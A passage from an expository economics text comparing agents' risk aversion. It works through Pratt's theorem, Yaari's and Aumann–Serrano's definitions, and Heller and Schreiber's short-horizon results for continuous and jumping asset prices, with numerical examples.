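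Jensen's inequality then leads from the concave transformation to certainty equivalents. Write c_A and c_B for the certainty equivalents of a gamble g. Then

U_A(c_A) = E[T(U_B(g))] ≤ T(E[U_B(g)]) = T(U_B(c_B)) = U_A(c_B)

Because U_A is increasing, c_A is no higher than c_B.

For the converse, suppose Ann's coefficient is lower than Ben's at some point x₀. Both curves are continuous, so it is also lower on an interval around x₀, and T is convex there. For a gamble whose outcomes all lie in that interval, Jensen's inequality is reversed, so Ann has the higher certainty equivalent. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* uses this argument to complete the proof.

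If x₀ is 50, such a gamble might pay 49 or 51. It has no chance of a loss, so it doesn't meet Heller and Schreiber's definition of a gamble. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1 would make it meet the definition, but would change the certainty equivalents too little to reverse their order. If x₀ is a loss, adding a tiny chance of an enormous gain can make the average positive with equally little effect on the certainty equivalents, provided that marginal utility falls towards zero as wealth grows, as it does for logarithmic and CARA utility.

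The remaining step concerns investment. Suppose that Ben's best investment in an asset is β units, each of which pays g. At his best scale, a slightly larger or smaller investment makes no first-order difference to his expected utility, so

E[g U_B'(βg)] = 0

If Ann held the same β units, the effect of a slightly larger investment on her expected utility would be

E[g U_A'(βg)] = E[g T'(U_B(βg)) U_B'(βg)]

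This is Ben's expression with each outcome weighted by T'. Since T' never rises with wealth, every loss is weighted by at least the value of T' at current wealth, and every gain by at most that value. The weights therefore cannot raise the expression above zero, so Ann's expected utility is flat or falling at β. Because her expected utility is concave in the amount invested, her best amount is β or less.

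In the other direction, suppose again that Ann's coefficient is below Ben's at x₀. A sure payment brings both of them to x₀, where they can invest in an asset with a small risk and a much smaller average gain. Each invests approximately the asset's average gain divided by the product of its variance and their own coefficient at x₀, so Ann invests more than Ben.

The ranking by optimal certainty equivalent follows from the ranking by ordinary certainty equivalent. If Ben values a gamble at least as highly as Ann does at every scale, then his highest value is at least as high as hers.

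### Insurance as an investment

The argument about investment also applies to insurance. HET Website's *The State-Preference Approach* uses a version of it to show that the more risk-averse of two agents buys more cover when the price exceeds the expected loss. Full insurance serves as the safe starting point, and each uninsured unit of loss serves as an investment. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of losing 50, and cover costs 0.12 per unit. Leaving one unit uninsured saves 0.12 but costs 1 if the loss occurs, for an average gain of 0.02.

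Suppose Ann has wealth of 80, Ben has wealth of 100, and both have logarithmic utility. Full cover costs 6, which would leave them with 74 and 94. Ann's best choice is to leave 14.0 of the possible loss of 50 uninsured, and Ben's is to leave 17.8, so she insures 36.0 and he insures 32.2. Her coefficient is higher than his after any given change in wealth, so she would buy more cover than he would at any price above 0.10 at which both buy some.

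Crawford finds it somewhat surprising that comparing certainty equivalents and comparing investments give the same ordering. This agreement depends on initial wealth being certain. When it is random, Pratt's ordering requires a further condition, such as the non-increasing risk aversion that Romer, Kihlstrom and Williams (1981) assume in *Risk Aversion with Random Initial Wealth*.

### Yaari's definition

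Yaari's *Some remarks on measures of risk aversion and on their uses* (1969) defines "more risk-averse" only in terms of choices. Ann is more risk-averse than Ben if, whenever Ben prefers a sure outcome to a gamble, Ann does too. Equivalently, for any sure outcome, the gambles Ann would take instead are a subset of those Ben would take.

For expected-utility agents, Yaari's definition is equivalent to the certainty-equivalent condition. Ben prefers a sure sum to a gamble when the sum exceeds his certainty equivalent. If Ann's certainty equivalent is never higher than his, the sum exceeds hers as well, so she prefers the sum too. Conversely, if Ann's were higher for some gamble, Ben would choose a sure sum between the two values while Ann would choose the gamble, which Yaari's definition rules out.

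The comparison has to cover every sure sum. Asking only whether each agent prefers a gamble to her current wealth gives a weaker condition, which is the one that matters when she can only accept or refuse the gamble.

Yaari's definition requires no utility function, so it also applies to people who don't maximize expected utility. Nor do the outcomes have to be amounts of money. In *Outside options and risk attitude*, Curello and colleagues prove that the definition remains equivalent to the concave-transformation condition for outcomes of any kind, such as jobs or places to live. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient is undefined for such outcomes, because one cannot differentiate utility with respect to a job.

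Their main result concerns agents with a fallback, such as a limited-liability company that can declare bankruptcy. Suppose the fallback has an uncertain value and the agent uses it only if her gamble turns out worse. An outcome with utility v is then worth the expected value of the larger of v and the fallback. Raising v slightly helps only if she doesn't use the fallback, and the probability of that rises with v. Her new utility is therefore a convex transformation of the old one, so access to a fallback always makes her less risk-averse in Yaari's sense.

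### Agents whose curves do not cross

Pratt's condition leaves many pairs of agents unranked. If Ann's coefficient is higher than Ben's at some points and lower at others, her premium is higher for some gambles and lower for others. A single number can therefore rank a set of agents by their premiums for every gamble only if no two of their coefficient curves cross, with each curve measured from that agent's current wealth.

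CARA agents meet this condition because their curves are horizontal lines. The coefficient ρ is consistent with their risk premiums, optimal allocations and optimal certainty equivalents for gambles of any distribution, as long as these values are finite. Assuming that gambles are normally distributed gives simple formulas and makes it possible to rank the gambles, but ranking the agents doesn't require that assumption.

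Agents with constant relative risk aversion and equal wealth also qualify. Their curves are γ/(w + x), so a higher γ gives a higher curve at every x. The gambles must leave both agents with positive wealth, since these utility functions may be undefined at zero or below.

A third group is people who share one utility function whose coefficient of absolute risk aversion falls strictly with wealth. If each person's coefficient is plotted against gains and losses from current wealth, the curves are the same falling curve shifted sideways, and the poorer person's is always higher. For example, if everyone has logarithmic utility, 1/w is a consistent index, where w is current wealth.

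When people differ in both wealth and γ, a single index may not rank them the same way for every gamble. Suppose Ann has a wealth of 400 and a relative risk aversion of 3, while Ben has a wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility, which gives him a relative risk aversion of 1. At current wealth, Ann's absolute risk aversion is 0.0075 and Ben's is 0.01. After a gain of x, hers is 3/(400 + x) and his is 1/(100 + x), so his is higher for gains below 50 and hers is higher for gains above 50. For Gamble 1, the even chance of gaining 12 or losing 10, Ann's premium is 0.45 and Ben's is 0.60. For Gamble 2, the even chance of gaining 200 or losing 20, hers is 36.0 and his is 35.1. Neither absolute risk aversion at current wealth nor relative risk aversion predicts both comparisons.

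### Curves that touch

Two risk-aversion curves may meet without crossing, and whether the ranking is consistent across decisions then depends on whether they meet only at isolated points or over an interval. Suppose Ben has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a coefficient of 0.01, while Ann's coefficient is 0.01 for gains up to 50 and 0.02 for larger gains.

| Risk premium | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
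|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.60 | 63.8 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 51.2 |

Gamble 1 never yields a gain above 50, so they value it identically. Their premiums for Gamble 2 differ, so this tie rules out a consistent index, as ties do in yes-or-no decisions. An index that gives Ann the higher number is still weakly consistent.

If the curves touch only at isolated points, there are no such ties. Every gamble covers some wealth levels where Ann's coefficient is strictly higher, so T is strictly concave and her certainty equivalent is strictly lower. The curves may touch at current wealth, and then Ann and Ben have the same Arrow–Pratt coefficient there even though she has the higher premium for every gamble. The coefficient at current wealth is therefore not a consistent index for the two of them, although one exists.

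### What happens when curves cross

The logarithmic agent with a wealth of 100 has a coefficient of 0.01. The table compares her with two CARA agents whose coefficients are 0.009 and 0.006, so an index based on current wealth would rank her as the most risk-averse of the three.

| | Logarithmic | CARA 0.009 | CARA 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1: optimal allocation | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| Gamble 1: certainty equivalent | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
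| Gamble 1: optimal certainty equivalent | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Gamble 2: optimal allocation | 2.25 | 1.16 | 1.74 |
| Gamble 2: certainty equivalent | 54.9 | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| Gamble 2: optimal certainty equivalent | 73.9 | 43.2 | 64.8 |

The ranking is correct by every measure for Gamble 1, but all of them show it is wrong for Gamble 2 when we compare her with the CARA agent whose coefficient is 0.009. She would invest nearly twice as much as he would in Gamble 2, and she values it at 54.9, compared with his 42.6.

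The reason is that her coefficient falls below 0.009 once she has gained more than about 11. Gamble 1 hardly reaches gains that large, but most of Gamble 2's range lies above that level. After a gain of 200, her marginal utility is a third of its current level, while his is a sixth. Relative to a small change in current wealth, the large gain is therefore worth much more to her than to him.

Compared with the second CARA agent, the logarithmic agent is more cautious by one measure and bolder by the other two, even for Gamble 2 alone. Her certainty equivalent for the whole gamble is lower, at 54.9 against 56.1, but she would choose a larger allocation and pay more for the chance to invest at the best scale.

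We can see how this can happen at the CARA agent's best allocation, 1.74 units, where he would gain 349 or lose 35. Measured as a multiple of its level at current wealth, his marginal utility is 0.123 after the gain and 1.233 after the loss. A further unit would add as much utility if he wins (200 × 0.123) as it would remove if he loses (20 × 1.233), about 24.7 in each case, so he stops there. At the same allocation, the logarithmic agent's marginal utility is 0.223 after the gain and 1.536 after the loss. A further unit would add 44.6 to her utility if she wins and remove 30.7 if she loses, so she continues up to 2.25 units.

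She is more averse than he is to the loss, but less averse to variation among large gains. At a scale of 1, the first difference slightly outweighs the second, so she values the position slightly less than he does. As the scale increases, the gains reach wealth levels where her coefficient is much lower than his, and between about 1.16 and 3.98 units she values the position more than he does. At still larger scales, the possible loss approaches her whole wealth, and she again values the position less than he does.

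This is consistent with Pratt's theorem, which makes the certainty-equivalent condition equivalent to the investment condition, because each condition covers all gambles. An agent with a lower certainty equivalent for every gamble invests less in every asset, but a lower certainty equivalent for one gamble doesn't determine which agent invests more in it. Neither of these two agents has the lower certainty equivalent for every gamble. Doubling Gamble 2 to an even chance of gaining 400 or losing 40 reverses their order, because the logarithmic agent values the doubled gamble at 73.2 and the CARA agent at 64.0.

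The ranking of two people can thus change from one decision to another even when the gamble is the same. For these two, inferring who would invest more in Gamble 2 from what each would pay for it gives the wrong answer.

### Investment from one known wealth

Pratt's condition is stricter than necessary if the only question is how much people invest from their current wealth. Gollier and Kimball (2018), in *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Economic Effects of Risk*, derive the exact condition for that case. Scale the two marginal utilities so that they are equal at current wealth. Ann invests no more than Ben in every asset if and only if her scaled marginal utility is no higher than his after every gain and no lower than his after every loss:

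U_A'(x)/U_A'(0) ≤ U_B'(x)/U_B'(0) for x > 0, and the reverse for x < 0

The first-order argument shows why this is sufficient. It compared the weight T' on each outcome only with the weight at current wealth, so it didn't need T' to keep falling as gains get larger. Pratt's condition is about the height of Ann's coefficient curve at each point. Gollier and Kimball's is about the area under the curve between current wealth and each point, so extra height near current wealth can make up for a lower curve further out.

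Suppose, for example, that Ben's coefficient is 0.01 throughout, while Ann's is 0.02 for the first 50 of any gain, 0.005 for the next 50, and 0.01 everywhere else. The curves cross, but the area under hers from zero to any gain is larger than the area under his, and the area from zero to any loss is the same, so she invests less than Ben in every asset. An index can rank the two consistently by investment but not by risk premium, because Ann has the lower premium for a gamble whose outcomes are nearly certain to lie between gains of 50 and 100.

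The same reasoning gives a partial ranking of the logarithmic agent and the CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.006. Their curves cross at a gain of about 67, but the area under hers remains larger up to a gain of about 158. She therefore invests less than he does in any asset unless his best position could gain more than 158. His best position could gain 17 in Gamble 1 and 349 in Gamble 2.

If Ann must invest no more than Ben from every common starting wealth, not only from current wealth, then each starting point is in turn the point where their marginal utilities are equal. If Ann's risk-aversion curve fell below Ben's over some stretch, she would invest more than he would when both started there. Gollier and Kimball show that this requirement is again Pratt's condition.

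### How one person's choices change with wealth

The theorem can also compare a person with herself at a different wealth. Let U_A(x) = u(w + x) describe her when she is poorer and U_B(x) = u(w* + x) when she is richer. If her absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, her risk-aversion curve when poorer is never below her curve when richer. Pratt's theorem then implies that, as she gets richer, her risk premiums never rise and she never invests less in any asset. Crawford also states the converse, that if no increase in wealth ever reduces her investment in any asset, her absolute risk aversion never rises with wealth.

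Arrow considered decreasing absolute risk aversion reasonable because it makes risky assets normal goods, which people buy more of as they get richer. If absolute risk aversion instead rises with wealth, as it does with quadratic utility, people buy less of these assets as they get richer, which makes them inferior goods. According to the HET Website, John Hicks joined Arrow in criticizing quadratic utility for this reason.

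A similar result holds for the share of wealth that a person invests, with relative risk aversion in place of absolute. Write final wealth as a multiple ε of current wealth, so that utility is u(wε). As a function of ε, this has the coefficient

−w u''(wε) / u'(wε)

which is the relative risk aversion at wealth wε, divided by ε. At any given ε, the comparison between a poorer and a richer self therefore depends only on their relative risk aversion. If it falls with wealth, the richer self invests at least as large a share in every asset, and if it rises, she invests no larger a share.

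Gamble 1 illustrates the possible combinations. The table shows how many units a person with each utility function would choose at wealth levels of 100 and 1,000.

| Utility function | Wealth 100 | Wealth 1,000 | Amount invested | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(x − 50) | 0.42 | 7.92 | rises | rises |
| ln(x) | 0.83 | 8.33 | rises | constant |
| ln(x + 100) | 1.67 | 9.17 | rises | falls |
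| −exp(−0.01x) | 0.83 | 0.83 | constant | falls |
| x − 0.0004x² | 9.43 | 2.05 | falls | falls |

The function ln(x − 50) could describe someone who needs 50 to live on and takes risks only with the rest. The function ln(x + 100) fits Arrow's hypothesis that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth while relative risk aversion rises. Under it, a tenfold increase in wealth multiplies the investment by only 5.5.

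## Short-term investments, where the coefficient at current wealth suffices

Gamble 2 reversed the ranking of the logarithmic agent and the CARA agents because it could take them to wealth levels where their coefficients are in a different order. A short investment usually leaves an agent's wealth close to where it started. Heller and Schreiber prove that, for short investments whose value moves without jumps, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient at current wealth correctly ranks all agents with smooth utility, regardless of their coefficients at other wealth levels.

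### Assets whose value moves continuously

Their model describes the gain g on an asset by the equation

dg = μ dt + σ dW

Over a very short time dt, the gain changes by a predictable amount, μ dt, and a random amount, σ dW. The drift μ is the average gain per unit of time, and the volatility σ sets the size of the random part. W is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate periods are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance equal to the length of its period.

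The variances of independent changes add up, so the variance of the gain grows in proportion to time and its standard deviation grows with the square root of time. The table shows this for an asset with a constant drift of 8 dollars a year and a volatility of 20 dollars. The last column shows the ratio of the third absolute central moment to the variance, and this ratio must be small for Pratt's approximation to work.

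| Holding period | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Third moment over variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 | 400 | 20 | 31.9 |
| One quarter | 2 | 100 | 10 | 16.0 |
| One week | 0.15 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| One day | 0.02 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.7 |

As the period t shrinks, the mean and variance fall in proportion to t, the third absolute moment in proportion to t^1.5 and the fourth in proportion to t², so over a short enough period only the mean and variance matter.

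The drift and volatility may change, as long as they change continuously, and only their starting values matter. This allows geometric Brownian motion, a common model of share prices in which drift and volatility are fixed percentages of the current price. Heller and Schreiber also require a limit on how much one unit of the asset can lose. Any asset whose price cannot fall below zero has such a limit.

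For any given t, the gain is an ordinary gamble, so each decision function has a value. One agent counts as more cautious than another if her value is lower for every short enough t and the ratio of their values does not approach 1 as t shrinks. For example, the logarithmic agent with a wealth of 100 and a CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.01 have the same coefficient today. Their premiums may differ slightly at every horizon, but the ratio of the premiums approaches 1, so the definition treats the two agents as equally cautious.

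### The theorem and its proof

Heller and Schreiber show in Theorem 1 that the coefficient ρ at current wealth is consistent, in this sense, with the risk premium, the optimal allocation and the optimal certainty equivalent. They also show that all agents rank the assets by σ for the premium, σ²/μ for the allocation and σ/μ for the optimal certainty equivalent, as CARA agents rank normal gambles.

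The proof begins with Pratt's expansion. For a gain with mean μt and variance σ²t, the premium is approximately half the variance times the coefficient at average final wealth, w + μt. Two errors made this kind of estimate unreliable for Gamble 2, and both disappear as t shrinks. Average final wealth approaches current wealth, so the coefficient there approaches ρ, and the higher-order terms become negligible relative to the variance. The premium per unit of time therefore has the limit

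π/t → ½ρσ²

The certainty equivalent of α units therefore has the same form as for a CARA agent and a normal gamble:

C(α) ≈ t × (αμ − ½ρα²σ²)

The length of the period multiplies the whole expression, so it changes the height of the curve but not the position of its peak. The optimal allocation approaches

α* → μ/(ρσ²)

An investor who will sell tomorrow therefore holds about as much of the risky asset as one who will sell next week, although she has less to gain from it.

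Because the curves are concave, their convergence at every point implies that their peaks converge too, which need not be true of curves that aren't concave. For any small distance δ, the limiting curve is higher at α* than at α* − δ or α* + δ. When t is short enough, expected utility as a function of α is close enough to its limit that it is also higher at α* than at the other two points. Since it is concave, it must then peak between those two points, so the best allocation lies within δ of α*.

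Substituting α* into the certainty equivalent gives the last result:

V/t → μ²/(2ρσ²)

The premium rises with ρ, while the allocation and the optimal certainty equivalent fall. If two agents have different coefficients, the ratio of their values for each of these quantities approaches either the ratio of their coefficients or its inverse, neither of which is 1.

The formal proof in the Heller and Schreiber appendix uses Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random processes of this kind. For an agent who holds α units, the lemma gives the initial rate of change of expected utility as

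αμu'(w) + ½α²σ²u''(w)

This formula depends on the agent only through two derivatives of utility at current wealth, and only their ratio matters because the unit of utility is arbitrary. The proof finds the limit along each possible path of the asset and then averages over the paths. The averaging also requires that the drift and volatility not become so extreme on very rare paths that those paths dominate the average, an assumption the paper does not state. Geometric Brownian motion satisfies it.

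The same rate determines whether an agent accepts one whole unit. With α equal to 1, the rate is positive exactly when her coefficient ρ is below 2μ/σ². Schreiber shows that an agent with ρ below this threshold accepts the asset for every short enough period. An agent with ρ above it rejects the asset. The coefficient is therefore weakly consistent with acceptance. Two agents exactly at the threshold may decide differently, because smaller terms then determine the decision, but weak consistency does not restrict agents with equal coefficients.

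Acceptance dominance leaves many pairs of ordinary gambles unranked, but Schreiber finds that it ranks every pair of assets over short horizons. It ranks them by σ²/(2μ), which is also the limit of Aumann and Serrano's index of riskiness as the period shrinks.

### Two agents and one asset

Suppose an asset has a price of 100 dollars, a drift of 8 dollars a year and a volatility of 20 dollars. Two agents have coefficients of 0.01 and 0.006 at their current wealth. For short periods, the formulas give the following values.

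| | Coefficient 0.01 | Coefficient 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal allocation | 2 units | 3.33 units |
| Risk premium for one unit, per year | 2 dollars | 1.20 dollars |
| Optimal certainty equivalent, per year | 8 dollars | 13.33 dollars |
| Largest holding the agent would accept | 4 units | 6.67 units |

Over one week, the premium is about 4 cents for the first agent and 2 cents for the second. The chance to invest is worth about 15 cents to the first and 26 cents to the second. If they had to take five units or none, the first would refuse and the second would accept.

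This calculation does not depend on how either agent would feel about a gain of 200 dollars. It is the same whether the first agent has CARA utility or a coefficient that falls steeply as she gets richer.

As with normal gambles, the coefficient also ranks agents correctly by the ordinary certainty equivalent. But agents may disagree about which of two assets is worth more, even over the shortest periods.

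### Percentage returns

Investors usually think of returns as percentages, and they can earn interest on money that they don't put at risk. Heller and Schreiber's Theorem 2 covers this case. Relative risk aversion γ at current wealth replaces the absolute coefficient, and the drift in excess of the interest rate r replaces the drift. The best share of wealth to invest is approximately

(μ − r)/(γσ²)

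Ann has a wealth of 400 and a relative risk aversion of 3, and Ben has a wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility. Their premiums rank them in opposite orders for Gamble 1 and Gamble 2. Suppose they can invest for a short time in an asset with a drift of 8 per cent a year and a volatility of 30 per cent, when the interest rate is 2 per cent. Ann invests about 22 per cent of her wealth, or 89 dollars, and Ben invests about 67 per cent of his, or 67 dollars. As with CARA agents, absolute risk aversion correctly ranks the amounts they invest, and relative risk aversion ranks the shares of wealth.

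In this version, accepting means putting all of one's wealth into the asset instead of lending it at interest. An agent accepts if γ is below 2(μ − r)/σ², which is 1.33 here, so Ben accepts and Ann refuses.

### How short is short?

For any two agents with different coefficients and any asset, the theorem guarantees that the agent with the higher coefficient has the higher premium if the period is short enough. It does not give one period that is short enough for every pair of agents. To see how much the limit varies, we can compare the logarithmic agent, whose wealth is 100, with three CARA agents. All four agents hold one unit of an asset that costs 100 dollars and follows geometric Brownian motion with a drift of 8 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent. The logarithmic agent's coefficient of 0.01 is the highest of the four, so her premium should also be the highest over a short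 enough period.

| CARA agent's coefficient | Her premium exceeds his for periods up to about |
|---|---|
| 0.006 | 7.5 years |
| 0.009 | 1.5 years |
| 0.0099 | 7.5 weeks |

Over longer periods, the asset is likely enough to reach prices at which her coefficient is below his, and the ranking reverses. The closer their coefficients are today, the shorter the period at which it reverses. The limit also depends on the asset. With four times the drift and twice the volatility, the price would reach the same distribution in a quarter of the time, so each period in the table would be a quarter as long.

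A correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct amounts. The short-term formula puts the logarithmic agent's premium at 2 dollars a year. Her true premium is about 2.1 dollars for one year but 40.3 dollars for ten years, about twice the 20 dollars the formula gives.

The idea that mean and variance suffice for small enough risks predates the theorem. Samuelson (1970) showed in *The Fundamental Approximation Theorem of Portfolio Analysis* that mean-variance analysis applies approximately to all utility functions when the distribution of returns is "compact", or concentrated enough. His result requires finite moments, but *Quadratic Approximations of the Portfolio Selection Problem* derives similar approximations for returns with infinite means and variances. Heller and Schreiber add results for the other decisions and specify the exact sense in which each ranking holds.

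More recent work examines how far the allocation formula is from the best choice when the period is not negligible. Whelan (2026), in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, objects that the usual derivation from Pratt's premium evaluates curvature at average final wealth but ignores how that wealth changes with the amount invested. This matters little over a short period, because the change is proportional to t. Whelan instead expands utility around the wealth an agent would have without the risky investment. Keeping terms up to the second order, he finds that the allocation is the usual one divided by 1 + S², where S is the Sharpe ratio over the holding period.

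Since S² equals μ²t/σ², the correction vanishes as t shrinks. For the asset with a drift of 8 and a volatility of 20, the correction reduces the first agent's holding from 2 units to 1.99 for a week, 1.97 for a month and 1.72 for a year. Using monthly data on US shares and government bonds from 1926 to 2026, Whelan estimates that S² is about 0.028 for the best mix. This would lower holdings by less than 3 per cent.

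The correction divides every agent's allocation by the same number, so it never changes who invests more. It is exact for quadratic utility but isn't always an improvement. For example, a CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.01 facing normally distributed gains would hold exactly 2 units over any period.

### Investors who can trade again

Heller and Schreiber's agents choose once and care only about their wealth at the end of a short period. Most investors can change their holdings later and have a longer future to consider. The economist Robert Merton studied such investors in continuous time. He analyzed how they choose their investments and consumption together in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection Under Uncertainty*, and extended the analysis to general utility functions in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model* (1971).

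If prices follow geometric Brownian motion, Merton proves, mean-variance rules hold without quadratic utility or normally distributed prices. All investors are content with some combination of the same two funds, whatever their utility, wealth or time horizon. When one asset is free of risk, an investor's characteristics affect the shares that she puts into the risky assets only through the number

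−J_W / (W J_WW)

Here J is the highest expected utility she can obtain from now on with wealth W, and the subscripts mark its first and second derivatives with respect to wealth. The number is the inverse of relative risk aversion, calculated from J instead of u.

One index can therefore still rank these investors at any moment, but it differs from the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of u at current wealth because J depends on all the wealth levels an investor may reach later. Suppose an investor with a wealth of 100 is saving for a date decades away, and her coefficient is 0.01 up to a wealth of 150 and much lower above it. She will invest more than a CARA saver whose coefficient is 0.01 at every wealth level, although their coefficients are equal today. If both had to sell next week, they would invest nearly the same amount.

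When prices follow other processes, J can also depend on current prices. The optimal portfolio then has extra terms, because an investor may want to hold assets that do well when her future opportunities worsen. These terms can also vary between investors, so a single coefficient no longer fully describes how their portfolios differ.

Merton's theory assumes that investors trade at every instant, without transaction costs. Magill and Constantinides (1976) consider its assumptions about continuous trading its main weakness, although they regard the approximation theorem that leads to continuous-time processes as the most fundamental justification for mean-variance theory. Modeling a single decision avoids the need for continuous trading, but it creates another difficulty for agents who borrow to invest.

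### Debt, negative wealth and kinks

Theorem 1 assumes that utility is defined at every level of wealth, including negative ones. Logarithmic utility is undefined at negative wealth, and this can change the ranking by allocation no matter how short the period is.

The logarithmic agent with a wealth of 100 dollars has a coefficient of 0.01, so the formula predicts that she will borrow 100 dollars to hold 2 units of the asset that costs 100 dollars. Under geometric Brownian motion, the price can fall below 50 dollars within any period, although this is extremely unlikely within a week. She would then owe more than she owned. Her utility falls without limit as her wealth approaches zero, so no possible gain can offset this outcome. If she cannot sell before the end of the period, she therefore never borrows, and her best holding is exactly 1 unit.

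A CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.015 would hold about 1.33 units over a short period. He invests more than she does even though his coefficient is higher, and shortening the period does not change this. Merton's continuous trading would solve the problem, because she could sell as the price fell and repay her debt in time. The theorem is also a good guide for her when the best position is too small to wipe out her wealth, as with Ben's investment of 67 dollars.

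The theorem also requires a smooth utility function. Suppose an agent's utility is a straight line except for a kink at her current wealth, so that each dollar lost counts 10 per cent more than each dollar gained. She has no Arrow–Pratt coefficient at that point, because the second derivative does not exist there.

One unit of the asset has an average gain of 8t. Its average loss over a short period, counting gains as zero, is about 0.4 × 20√t, or 8√t. The kink adds a tenth of this, 0.8√t, to the cost. As t shrinks, √t falls more slowly than t, so the cost eventually exceeds the gain. She rejects the asset for periods of less than about three days and accepts it for longer ones. Over short enough periods, she is more cautious than any agent with smooth utility, however high that agent's coefficient.

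### Prices that jump

Some prices move suddenly, for example when a company announces the result of a drug trial. Heller and Schreiber show that agents can disagree about the riskiness of such assets even over the shortest periods. They start with two gambles that two agents rank differently and build an asset from each. Each asset's value stays constant except at random moments, which arrive at an average rate of λ per unit of time, when it jumps by an amount drawn from its gamble.

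Over a short period, the value probably doesn't change at all, and the chance of two jumps is negligible. Whether to accept the asset therefore depends on the effect of a single jump. The agents disagree about the two assets just as they disagree about the two gambles, so no risk index can be consistent with their decisions.

A parallel argument applies to indices of risk aversion. Let h be the size of a jump. The chance of one jump during a short period t is about λt, so holding α units changes expected utility by about

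λt × (E[u(w + αh)] − u(w))

The factor λt is the same for every agent and every α. An agent therefore accepts the asset if she would accept h as a single gamble, apart from borderline cases, and her optimal allocation approaches the one she would choose for h. Shortening the period makes continuous changes smaller, but it makes jumps rarer without reducing their size, so utility far from current wealth still matters.

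The table compares the logarithmic agent, whose coefficient is 0.01, with the CARA agent, whose coefficient is 0.009. One asset has jumps distributed like Gamble 1, and the other like Gamble 2. The premium is for one unit of the asset, divided by the expected number of jumps.

| | Logarithmic agent | CARA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps like Gamble 1: optimal allocation | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Jumps like Gamble 1: premium per expected jump | 0.60 | 0.54 |
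| Jumps like Gamble 2: optimal allocation | 2.25 | 1.16 |
| Jumps like Gamble 2: premium per expected jump | 46.2 | 54.6 |

By both measures, she is more cautious than he is about the first asset and less cautious about the second, so no risk-aversion index can rank them correctly for both assets, however short the investment.

For acceptance and allocation, a reversal between two single gambles always carries over to the assets built from them. A reversal in premiums may not, because a small probability p of facing h is worth about p times the expected utility gain from h, converted into money at current marginal utility, rather than p times the certainty equivalent of h. For example, a CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.0065 has a higher premium than the logarithmic agent for Gamble 2 as a single gamble, 36.4 against 35.1. When the gamble is a rare jump, the CARA agent has the lower premium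 per expected jump, 44.7 against 46.2.

Many assets combine continuous movement with occasional jumps. The initial rate of change of expected utility is then the sum of two parts:

αμu'(w) + ½α²σ²u''(w) + λ × (E[u(w + αh)] − u(w))

Only the continuous part depends on the agent solely through the derivatives of her utility at current wealth. If the jumps are small enough for Pratt's approximation, the coefficient at current wealth also describes the last term well, and it will rank agents correctly unless their coefficients are very close. If a jump could double or halve an agent's wealth, her coefficient today is not a sufficient guide, even if she will sell tomorrow.

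## Decisions to accept or reject a gamble

An agent who must accept or reject a whole gamble cannot scale it down to keep her wealth near its current level. When prices move without jumps, the coefficient of risk aversion at current wealth is weakly consistent with acceptance over short enough periods. For larger gambles, it can rank two agents in the wrong order.

A logarithmic agent with wealth of 25 therefore has a coefficient of 0.04, which is higher than a CARA agent's coefficient of 0.035. Gamble 2, the even chance of gaining 200 or losing 20, would leave the logarithmic agent with 225 or 5. We can explain the two agents' decisions by dividing each agent's changes in utility by marginal utility at current wealth, which expresses the changes in money.

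| Gamble 2 | Logarithmic agent, 0.04 | CARA agent, 0.035 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of gaining 200 | 54.9 | 28.5 |
| Cost of losing 20 | 40.2 | 29.0 |
| Certainty equivalent | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| Decision | accepts | refuses |

The loss lowers her utility more than his, as her higher coefficient suggests. But no gain, however large, can raise his utility by more than 1/0.035, or about 28.6. Losing 20 would lower it by more than that, so he would refuse an even chance of losing 20 whatever he could win.

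With small stakes, their decisions reverse. She refuses an even chance of gaining 1.04 or losing 1, but he accepts it. An index that ranks either of them above the other is therefore wrong for one of the two gambles, so even a weakly consistent index has to give them the same number.

The table also points to the exact condition for ranking two agents by acceptance. Scale Ann's and Ben's utilities so that both are zero, with a slope of one, at current wealth. Ben accepts every gamble that Ann accepts if and only if

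U_A(x) ≤ U_B(x) for every x

If Ann's utility curve is never above Ben's, a gamble's expected utility is never higher for her than for him, so he accepts whenever she does. If her curve is above his at some gain, we can pair that gain with a tiny loss, which lowers their utility by almost the same amount. At some odds, she accepts this gamble and he refuses it. The same argument works if her curve is above his at some loss, which we pair with a tiny gain. The condition that her curve is never above his is weaker than the condition for investment, which compares the slopes of the two curves. The investment condition is weaker than Pratt's.

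### Uniform risk aversion

Aumann and Serrano wanted to compare people's risk aversion in a way that holds for every gamble and at every level of wealth. They call Ann uniformly no less risk-averse than Ben if, whenever she accepts a gamble at some level of wealth, he accepts it at any level of wealth. She is uniformly more risk-averse if, in addition, this condition fails when Ann and Ben swap roles. The definition compares utility functions, since each person's wealth can vary freely.

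Ann meets this definition exactly when her lowest coefficient, over all wealth levels, is at least as high as Ben's highest. Her coefficient is then never below his, whatever wealth each of them has. By Pratt's theorem, her certainty equivalent for any gamble is no higher than his, so he accepts any gamble that she accepts.

For the converse, suppose Ann's coefficient is 0.03 at one wealth and Ben's is 0.04 at another. Hart (2011), in *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, constructs a gamble that separates such a pair. It wins or loses a small amount ε, and its probability of winning is

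exp(βε) / (1 + exp(βε))

A CARA agent with coefficient β is indifferent to this gamble. If β is 0.035 and ε is small enough, Ann accepts the gamble at her wealth and Ben rejects it at his.

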